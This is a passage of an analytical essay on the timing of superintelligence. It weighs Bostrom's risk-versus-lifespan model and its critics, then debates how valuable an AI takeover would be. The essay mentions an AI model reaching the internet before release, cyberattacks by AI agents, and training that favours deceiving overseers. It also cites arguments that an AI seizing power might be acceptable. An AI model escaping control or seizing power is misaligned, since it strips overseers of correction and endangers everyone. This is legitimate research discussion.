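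(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, and so *x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom estimates that an average person today has 40 years left to live, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a launch, people would die at the same rate as healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

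| Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a successful launch | Quality of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | unchanged | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | unchanged | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | doubled | 67% |

In the first row, a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. The other two rows assume that medicine improves without defeating ageing. Even then, people who care only about their expected number of good years should accept up to a one-in-three chance of death for 20 more years, or up to a two-in-three chance if all their remaining years were also twice as good.

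### Waiting for safer AI

Most decisions about launching advanced AI include the option of launching it later. If researchers can make AI safer over time, waiting lowers the risk to people now alive, but some of them will die before the launch. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives existing people the longest life expectancy.

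His solution amounts to a threshold. Suppose the risk currently stands at *P* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so that another year of waiting removes about *r* × *P* of it. The same year brings a probability *m*₀ of dying first, and that death costs someone the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *P*. The year also contains a little ordinary life, worth *m*₁ when a 1,400-year life counts as 1. Waiting stops being worthwhile when gain and loss are equal:

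*r* × *P* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *P*), and so *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. With no safety progress, *r* is zero and the threshold is 97 per cent, as in the simple rule. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
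|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, for different reasons. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, a year of waiting buys less safety than it costs in deaths, so the threshold is high and most starting risks are already below it. If research removes 90 per cent a year, people should hold out for a risk of about 1 per cent, but they reach it in under two years. Long delays need a high starting risk together with slow but real progress. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives 31 years. (The table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*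 gives 14.3 years for this case, evidently a misprint.)

The calculation depends heavily on how many people die during a short delay, and Bostrom's simplification favours haste by overstating that number. He assumes a constant yearly risk of death of 2.5 per cent, which gives the right life expectancy but is higher than the current death rate. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, a starting AI risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about 11 years, compared with Bostrom's eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the exact answer is somewhat shorter, but still close to a decade. The correction doesn't affect the 97 per cent rule, which uses only total life expectancy.

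### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three refinements, the first of which is pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the centuries that superintelligence might add to a life count for very little. A life with 40 expected years left is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and one with 1,400 years left is worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never therefore drops from 97 to 44 per cent, and even immortality could not raise it above 46.

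In the second refinement, life after a launch is twice as good as life before it. This instead favors launching sooner, since people lose something by waiting even if they survive the wait. The effect is limited, because once the new life is much better than the old one, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching it, and making the new life another thousand times better changes little.

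The third is diminishing value. Ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390, and few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Economists describe such preferences with a curvature parameter, which is zero when every extra year counts equally. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. At that value, doubling a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes them about 1.67 times as valuable, so the person would accept the gamble only if the chance of success were at least 60 per cent.

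The table adds the refinements one after another. In each column heading, the first figure is the starting risk and the second is how much that risk falls each year.

| Version of the model | 20%, falling by 10% | 50%, falling by 10% | 50%, falling by 1% | 80%, falling by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
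| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
| And curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| Risk remaining at launch in the last version | 17.9% | 20.6% | 47.9% | 58.1% |

Bostrom concludes that these refinements shift the best launch date without overturning the basic result. That holds if safety research moves fast. When research halves the risk every year, a starting risk of 50 per cent justifies a delay of 3.2 to 3.9 years in all four versions. But when it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the same starting risk justifies anything from no delay to 29 years, depending on how people value time and comfort.

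A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the delay, depending on how good life is after a launch. If life is then longer but no better than now, raising the rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent lengthens the delay in the second column from 10.4 to 11.3 years. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future more want the improvement sooner.

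The last row of the table shows that even after waiting for the best moment, people in this model launch with roughly a 20% chance that everyone dies, or close to 50% if research is slow. Bostrom's delays are short partly because he lets existing people accept risks this large for the sake of longer lives.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate, because nobody has yet built the systems that researchers most need to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives from the time between its arrival and its full deployment. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects rapid progress just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work, and then diminishing returns.

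In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The best pause is about three and a half months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent. Each pause ends exactly when the rate of progress drops. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by nearly half, for example from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent.

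If safety improves faster once AGI exists, there is a reason to build AGI sooner and then pause before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would arrive in five years, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. People who can choose only the length of the final pause should launch 1.3 years after AGI arrives, at a risk of about 20 per cent. People who could also bring AGI forward should build it immediately and launch after the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk about six percentage points higher.

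The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom argues is plausible but does not derive from evidence. He also assumes that an AGI does no catastrophic harm until someone deploys it. In 2026 an OpenAI research model reached the internet before any release, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption. If an undeployed AGI can escape or seize power, the last stretch before deployment is dangerous, and hurrying towards it is riskier than in Bostrom's model.

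The final pause should be shorter if AI short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the means to build bioweapons, because more people would die during the wait. Anti-ageing medicine that arrived without AGI would lengthen it. In the scenario with AGI available at once and a starting risk of 50 per cent, cutting the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5 per cent.

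In Bostrom's version with safety tests, nobody knows the true risk at the outset, and an AI system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is then better than fixing a launch date in advance. In his scenario with AGI five years away and 5 per cent yearly progress, testing adds almost two years to the average pause and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In other scenarios, testing leads to an earlier launch. These results assume that decision-makers would stop after a failed test.

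Bostrom thinks a late pause works best if the leading developer uses its technical lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the lead is now only a few months, whoever holds it, which is shorter than most of the pauses his model favours. A government moratorium could last longer but might push the work into military programmes or to less careful countries.

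### Who should want to wait

Some people have more to lose by waiting than others. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic formula gives an optimal delay of zero for someone with eight years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one than people who are already comfortable.

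Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor all have an interest in speed. He points out that average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old get extra weight. The comparison is more complicated if it is dying young, because medical progress may let today's children live longer than today's pensioners. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. That view would justify much longer delays, because the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose the decades that matter most. He rejects it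 because he suspects that people find extra years unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead judge by how people's lives turn out. If a launch fails, the worst-off people in history may include every child alive that day, because they would have had the shortest lives. Giving these children extra weight counts against taking the risk, and it could outweigh the extra weight given to the old.

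### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

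Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and would leave people with extremely unequal lives. The reader fairly answered that the same comparison applies to whatever risk remains in the later models. In the refined version above, a launch with a remaining risk of 20.6 per cent gives each person the same prospects as a lottery that kills about 1.6 billion of eight billion people. Someone who objects to that lottery only because the killing is deliberate can still accept Bostrom's launch, but someone who objects to the number of deaths has to explain why a chance of losing everyone is better.

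Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. In the paper, Bostrom considers concern for family but expects its effects roughly to cancel out, since the young also love parents and grandparents who may not survive a delay. In reply to Kulveit, he agreed that concern for children by itself favours delay. He thought AI could help people understand their world, and he said the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had left for later. He also said that he studies the person-affecting view as one element of a more complex ethics, not as his overall position.

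Even a modest wish for the world to continue after one's own death can lengthen the best delay from months to a decade, because life expectancy changes little over a wide range of launch dates. Another reader recalculated the basic model, which leaves out this wish, for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Those willing to give up a tenth wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years of life. The longer delay reduces the risk that everyone dies from 19 to about 6 per cent. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy delayed every launch date in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years.

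Critics disagreed about how common such concern is. One commenter argued that almost everyone would find it monstrous to be indifferent to extinction as long as those now alive end their days happily, and that such indifference would imply earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Another pointed to falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and the finding of Schubert and his colleagues that few people call extinction uniquely bad when asked without prompting. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with debts. These policies suggest that the future carries limited weight in practice, but they do not show that the weight is zero, and the recalculation requires only a small weight.

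In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a convenient defence. If anyone attacks the recommendations, Bostrom can say that he was only following a person-affecting view to its conclusions, while the paper still lends support to people who want to race. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that counts future generations. He also objects that Bostrom substitutes well-being for people's actual preferences. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

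The accusation is partly right. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis in the subtitle, and he writes that it does not by itself support any policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and his slogan about harbours is easy to quote without the assumptions behind it. Häggström's guess about the average person is plausible, but he offers no survey, and people might change their answers to a strange question about living for a thousand years once they had thought about it. A patient's refusal of surgery still counts, even if a doctor could show that the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

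The calculation is also optimistic about who benefits. It assumes that everyone alive at a successful launch gets the longer life, whereas new treatments usually reach the rich first. If only a tenth of humanity received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple rule would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. For the other nine tenths, no risk would be worth taking unless superintelligence improved their lives in some other way. Death is also the worst outcome in the model. One reader, who feared that a powerful few would use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, pointed out that this could be far worse than dying.

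### What growth is worth when it might kill everyone

Economists have studied a similar trade-off involving income instead of lifespan. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University considers a planner who can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run it depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

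A simple model shows why it can be worth running a risky AI for a time and then stopping. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and the planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that, at today's living standards, people value a year of life as much as six years' consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10 per cent to consumption and takes away 1 per cent of the expected value of being alive. That is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, so the planner should run it at first. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and life more, so at some point the planner should switch it off.

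How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 a quarter as much. These values apply to consumption and are not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26, which applies to years of life.

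| Curvature | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

At a curvature of 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction because another doubling is always worthwhile. At 2 or 3, they stop within a few years because they already have most of the well-being that money can buy. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should never start, whatever the curvature, because the limit would then be five years' consumption and a year of life is already worth more than that.

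Jones finds that people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. A longer life adds whole new years, while more wealth only improves years that are already good. Bostrom's launch rule illustrates this if *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the well-being that a year of consumption provides. In the example above with a curvature of 2, a year of life scores 6 today and could never score more than 7, however rich people became. So even unlimited wealth justifies a one-off extinction risk of no more than 14 per cent (1 − 6/7). If the launch also halved yearly mortality and so doubled life expectancy, the limit would be 57 per cent (1 − 6/14). At a curvature of 3, the two limits are 8 and 54 per cent.

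For people now alive, the case for accepting a high risk rests mainly on medicine. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring wealth but few extra years of life should accept a risk of a few per cent at most, unless further consumption keeps its value unusually well. Someone who expects it to defeat ageing within their lifetime can reach Bostrom's conclusions, but that expectation needs more scrutiny than he gives it. He allows for medical breakthroughs without AGI and shows that they would lengthen the best delay, but he does not estimate how likely they are. He also subtracts nothing for the years that trials and worldwide distribution would take after a launch, although he cites these same obstacles when he doubts that AI short of AGI could quickly lower death rates.

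### Paying for safety

Safety research takes money as well as time. In "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025), Jones estimates what people should be willing to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe. The best level of spending averages over 8 per cent of GDP a year across his simulations. In most of the cases he considers, it is at least 1 per cent, even with no weight given to future generations.

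Such sums follow directly from the value people place on their own lives. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and people have 40 years left, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about 2.4 years' consumption to each of them. Spread over two decades, that is 12 per cent of each year's consumption. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth 1.2 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody knows, but people would be willing to pay a lot to remove even a modest risk.

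Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares the welfare effects of scenarios ranging from human extinction to extreme abundance. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety and alignment research, and that current spending is far too small. In some of their cases, a representative individual would prefer that nobody build transformative AI.

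These results are also relevant to a slowdown, because it gives up some growth for safety. If the curvature is 2 or more, people in rich countries lose little well-being when growth comes a few years later. The deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented are a much greater loss, and most of them would be among people who are already old or ill.

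## The value of a future controlled by AI

In the earlier example with three outcomes, where extinction scored 0 and flourishing scored 1, a delay was worthwhile only if an AI-controlled future scored below two thirds. Unlike an asteroid strike, which could leave a dead planet, an AI takeover would leave systems that pursue goals, build things and perhaps have experiences of their own. The score depends on what those systems do and on what happens to the humans. Many people who want to slow AI down treat the score as close to zero, because they count a takeover as the same kind of catastrophe as an asteroid strike.

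### Degrees of losing control

In most writing on AI safety, "loss of control" means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reach them reliably, provided that success is not a foregone conclusion. Control in this sense comes in levels. A family in an AI-run world might still choose its meals, friends and hobbies but have no influence over whether the machines dismantle the Moon. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated systems disrupted the food supply.

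A takeover could leave humans in roughly three conditions.

| Condition | What happens to humans |
|---|---|
| Dead | AI systems kill everyone, or let everyone die, and carry on alone. |
| Alive on a small share | Humans run their own affairs with a tiny part of the resources within reach, and AI systems use the rest. |
| Comfortable without a say | Humans are rich and safe, but AI systems make all the important decisions, including those about humans. |

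Whether an AI takeover would kill people now alive or leave them in comfort matters more to them than almost anything else, but it hardly matters on the total view, because eight billion people are very few compared with the minds that could fill the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took this position in an online exchange in 2023. He thought a misaligned takeover was unlikely to kill everyone, and he did not think it would be much worse if it did, since AI systems would decide how to use the universe either way.

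### A small share of a large universe

The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AGI is built soon, humanity will likely survive but with only a small share of resources. A mature superintelligence would gain nothing from human labour, so it would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. Keeping people alive and well would take almost none of its resources, so it would need only slight goodwill to do so. Humans would show similar goodwill if they saved a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out because they could do it easily and safely. Training on human writing might give a superintelligence that much goodwill.

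Readers disagreed about whether slight goodwill would be enough for an AI to keep humanity alive. One pointed out that leaving the Earth enough sunlight might take as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and that billionaires do not give everybody a couple of dollars. Another replied that people do spend a little of their wealth on endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. A superintelligence in a hurry to use the Earth's material might also kill everyone and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve the species but none of the people.

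The value of a future in which humanity keeps only a small share of resources depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources diminishes. According to the essay, about four billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose humanity kept one of them and the AI systems did nothing worthwhile with the rest. That future would score one four-billionth if value rises in proportion to resources, but close to 1 if long, rich lives for everyone are about as good as things get.

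Greenblatt believes a trillionth of the universe's resources would easily let all humans live as long as they wanted. He also thinks that whether additional resources have diminishing returns divides people more than the choice between person-affecting and impersonal views. Someone who cared only about existing people, but valued resources in proportion to their quantity, would want to fill the universe with happy copies of those people, so they would also consider losing the universe a disaster.

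The essay concludes that humanity should be patient. If AI systems would leave people only a small share of the future within ten years, waiting even 1,000 years to keep much more would be worthwhile. Something else might destroy humanity in the meantime, but the essay argues that nearly all such dangers would be human-made and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause could probably control them too. This is too optimistic. A lasting pause would show that governments can cooperate, but policing large data centres is a different task from stopping a small group from engineering a virus.

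### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, argued in 2025 that the usual case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. His target was the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often cite Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed. Barnett's reasoning has five steps:

1. An impartial utilitarian counts welfare equally wherever it occurs, whether in humans, animals or machines.
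2. After an AI takeover, civilisation would continue under AI systems, which could spread through the universe.
3. Nobody has shown that these systems would create less welfare than humans would.
4. An impartial utilitarian therefore has no good reason to treat a takeover as the loss of nearly all future value.
5. What remains is the harm to people alive at the time, and delay harms them too.

Anyone who still gives overwhelming weight to preventing an AI takeover must either care about the human species for its own sake, which Barnett calls speciesist, or show that futures run by AI would be worse. Barnett accepts that someone might show this, but complains that advocates of delay seldom try.

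To illustrate the last step, he supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. About 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, would die during the pause, while it would lower each person's risk of death from AI by 1 percentage point. The comparison assumes that AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the first day. If AI would have prevented fewer than about one in eight of them, the pause would save more lives than it would lose, even without counting future generations.

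Step 4 requires a stronger claim than Barnett's "comparable value" suggests. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, assuming that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If a takeover instead leaves a fraction *a* of the value, the permissible delay shrinks to ten million years × (1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.9, it is still a million years. A ten-year delay would be too long only if *a* exceeded 0.999999. An impartial utilitarian could reach such a figure only by expecting AI systems to do as well as humans on average, with the chance that they do better offsetting the chance that they do worse.

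Barnett says that people know so little about AI civilisations that they should suspend judgement about whether those civilisations would be better or worse than human ones. But not knowing which of two things is better does not make their expected values equal. Someone might think that AI systems have a 50 per cent chance of creating nothing worthwhile and a 50 per cent chance of creating slightly more welfare than humans would. That person does not know which would be better, but should still expect AI systems to create about half as much welfare as humans would.

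A high score weakens the case for delay much more if the delay also raises the risk of extinction from other causes, as in the three-outcome example.

### Conscious machines and what they would build

A takeover by machines that feel nothing could leave a universe in which nothing matters to anyone. Barnett expects at least many advanced AI systems to be conscious or to have preferences that count morally. Many effective altruists who think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, expect the same. Barnett also points out that doubt about this has a limited effect on the expected value of a future controlled by AI. If AI minds have a 70 per cent chance of being conscious and would otherwise be as happy and numerous as humans, that value falls by only 30 per cent. AI minds might also have more intense experiences than people do.

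If no computer can be conscious, the best human-run futures would also contain far fewer conscious beings than supposed, because much of their expected population consists of digital minds. But people who cared about welfare could study which minds have experiences and decide what to build accordingly, while AI systems with no interest in welfare might never investigate the question.

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks which unaligned AI systems would be good successors, meaning that people should be happy to hand the world to them. He argues that such systems could resemble corporations as easily as they could resemble children, the comparison many readers think of first. Children grow up to want different things from their parents and still lead worthwhile lives, but an automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy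 maximising some goal descended from profit might have no moral value at all.

In the discussion of the essay, Christiano said that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. A ruling AI might want to fill space with some structure that happens to be conscious, but he would expect little good from this because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* similarly argued that conscious beings will not necessarily do good things, even for conscious machines. Another commenter replied that the same uncertainty applies to every future, and that a world with vast numbers of conscious unaligned AIs could be wonderful. Both commenters are right, but the second one's reply gives no reason to expect such worlds to be very good on average.

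Christiano gives one example of an unaligned successor that he might welcome. People would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. He calls the plan implausible but finds the golden rule argument for it compelling, since people in the simulated beings' position would want their creators to trust them. The creators could also run tests first and release only beings who would do the same for others. A critic thought predicting an alien society's behaviour this well might be as hard as aligning an AI. Another said that anyone who trusted the simulated beings would do so because they expected those beings to share enough human values.

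That last objection seems right. A reader can agree with Barnett that belonging to the human species is not what matters and still expect AI systems to do badly by default, because goals that suit a training process need not include anybody's welfare. Christiano himself would prefer to align AI.

### What a successful takeover reveals

Barnett thinks critics exaggerate how strange AI goals would be. His earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, traces much of the pessimism to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Real developers train their systems on human writing and try to give them decent goals. He also observes that few humans are utilitarians, so a human-run future would not aim to maximise welfare either. One critic in the discussion of the post granted that none of his own considerations made a clear and strong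 case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

Greenblatt expects worse mainly because, if AI systems have seized power against their makers' wishes, the attempt to give them good goals has probably failed at least in part. He imagines a system that processes the equivalent of 100 million years of mostly low-quality text before its developers select it for results. Some of that selection would favor deceiving its overseers and ruthlessly pursuing reward. Barnett replies that evolution and human society also reward deception, so the same argument would count against humans and aliens.

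Greenblatt also values what humans could do if they stayed in charge. They could use AI to do a great deal of scientific and philosophical research, think for as long as that remained useful, and only then decide what kinds of minds should inherit the universe. He does not expect ordinary humans to use much of the universe's resources in the best future. After a takeover, AIs would decide which minds inherit the universe based on whatever goals training happened to give them. This is a stronger reason for human control than loyalty to the species, but it depends on people reflecting before they decide.

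Other critics appeal to fairness. Barnett compares AI replacing humans with one generation replacing another, since in both cases everyone now alive dies and someone else takes charge. One critic answers that people share genes and culture with the next generation, so they pass on much of what they value. People also have obligations, through contracts and inheritance, to those who come soon after them, and may not be entitled to trade away their descendants' influence. A takeover would also differ from generational change because children do not normally kill their parents or take the family home by force. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be treated this way can oppose a takeover even if the AI systems would be happier than humans, although a sum of everyone's welfare would not count the violation of that right.

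### Human dictators and careful human control

If humans stay in charge, a small group could still use AI to seize permanent power, rather than thoughtful people deciding the future together. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) compares such a takeover with one by AI. He starts by comparing the average human with the average AI. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI and can monitor their systems much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He found the AI systems of the time kinder, more honest and less selfish than most people.

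However, only some AIs and some humans would seize power, so the relevant comparison is between those that would, not between the average AI and the average human. People know roughly how much human values vary but know far less about the values of future AI systems. The resulting wider spread of possible AI values can reverse the ranking. Suppose, for example, that values follow a bell curve, higher scores are better, and only those who score below −1 take over. The averages and spreads below are invented.

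| | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Average score among those who take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −2.8 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that take over are worse. Davidson then argues that this picture is too harsh on AI, because whether a system seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and cooperation than on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make an AI corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown), but it would be weaker evidence that they had also failed to make it care about good things.

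A human's willingness to take over may itself be a sign of bad character. Davidson expects would-be dictators to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and he thinks sadism and revenge are more likely in humans than in AI. But a dictator with secure power and unlimited wealth would have fewer reasons to hurt people. AI systems able to take over would probably be more competent than a human ruler and make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

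Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. But a commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people who had discussed the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, so the view is less established than his reasoning may make it seem. Davidson also acknowledges that his case is weakened by companies increasingly training AI on automated tasks such as programming, which reward efficiency and success. An AI driven by efficiency and success could use the future for something almost worthless to humans. The July cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents fit this worry better than they fit his description of kind and cooperative assistants.

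In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) questions the value of even peaceful human control. He guesses that a world run according to a fair compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one. He expects a world under human control to lack moral guidance, and guesses that such a world would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. On these guesses, human control would achieve less than 1 per cent of the value of the best possible future. He expects people to ignore surprising moral advice because few of them consult philosophers or act on inconvenient conclusions today.

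His proposal would not make a takeover attractive, because an AI that seizes power has failed his requirement that it not be scheming. Before giving AI systems power, he wants strong evidence that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy and will revise their values for good reasons. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If his estimates are right, keeping humans in charge forever is less valuable, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would give up a great deal of value.

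Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, raise another problem with human control. They argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely difficult to avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI. A future in which people stay in charge by keeping billions of conscious machines in servitude might score well below 1, even if every human in it is happy.

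### Numerical estimates

Several participants in these debates have estimated the value of futures without humans in charge. Their estimates are all guesses, and Barnett and Greenblatt both said they had not thought about the question for long. The table gives each estimate as a share of the value of the same person's good outcome. That outcome is human control for Greenblatt and for John David Pressman, who writes essays about AI. For Barnett, it is aligned AI built immediately.

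| Whose estimate | Future | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Misaligned AI takes over | 10–30% |
| Greenblatt | Aliens inherit the universe | 50–90% |
| Barnett | People build unaligned AI immediately | 15% |
| Barnett | People build unaligned AI in 100 years | 25% |
| Barnett | People build aligned AI in 100 years | 50% |
| Pressman | AI with a human-like temperament kills humanity and settles the universe | 70% |

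Barnett's figures are surprisingly low for someone who doubts that AI control would be much worse than human control. They reflect his personal values as well as his utilitarian ones. He cares about people alive today, their relationships and their current values, much of which will be gone in a century. This is also why he halves the value of aligned AI that arrives late.

On his numbers, building AI sooner is not always better. If AI built now has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned, it is worth 0.32 on his scale (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.15). Waiting a century would be worth slightly more, 0.325, if it raised the chance to 30 per cent. If the chance is already 50 per cent, building now is worth 0.575, and waiting a century would be worse however much safety improved, because even certain alignment would be worth only 0.5 by then.

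Pressman uses his figure to argue against a long pause. He imagines a choice between building AI, with a 10 per cent chance of murderous successors, and pausing for 30 years, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation. If the ruined world is worth 0, building AI is worth 0.97 and pausing 0.85. The value of the successors makes little difference, because building AI would be worth 0.90 even if they were worth nothing. The result comes from assuming that war is more likely than takeover, that the pause removes the risk from AI, and that AI removes the risk of war.

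In the three-outcome example, the delay gains 0.011 if AI control scores 0.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, and loses 0.001 if it scores 0.7, Pressman's figure. Pressman's is the only one of these estimates that would reverse the decision, and it covers only takeovers by AI systems fairly similar to humans.

### Three AI-run worlds

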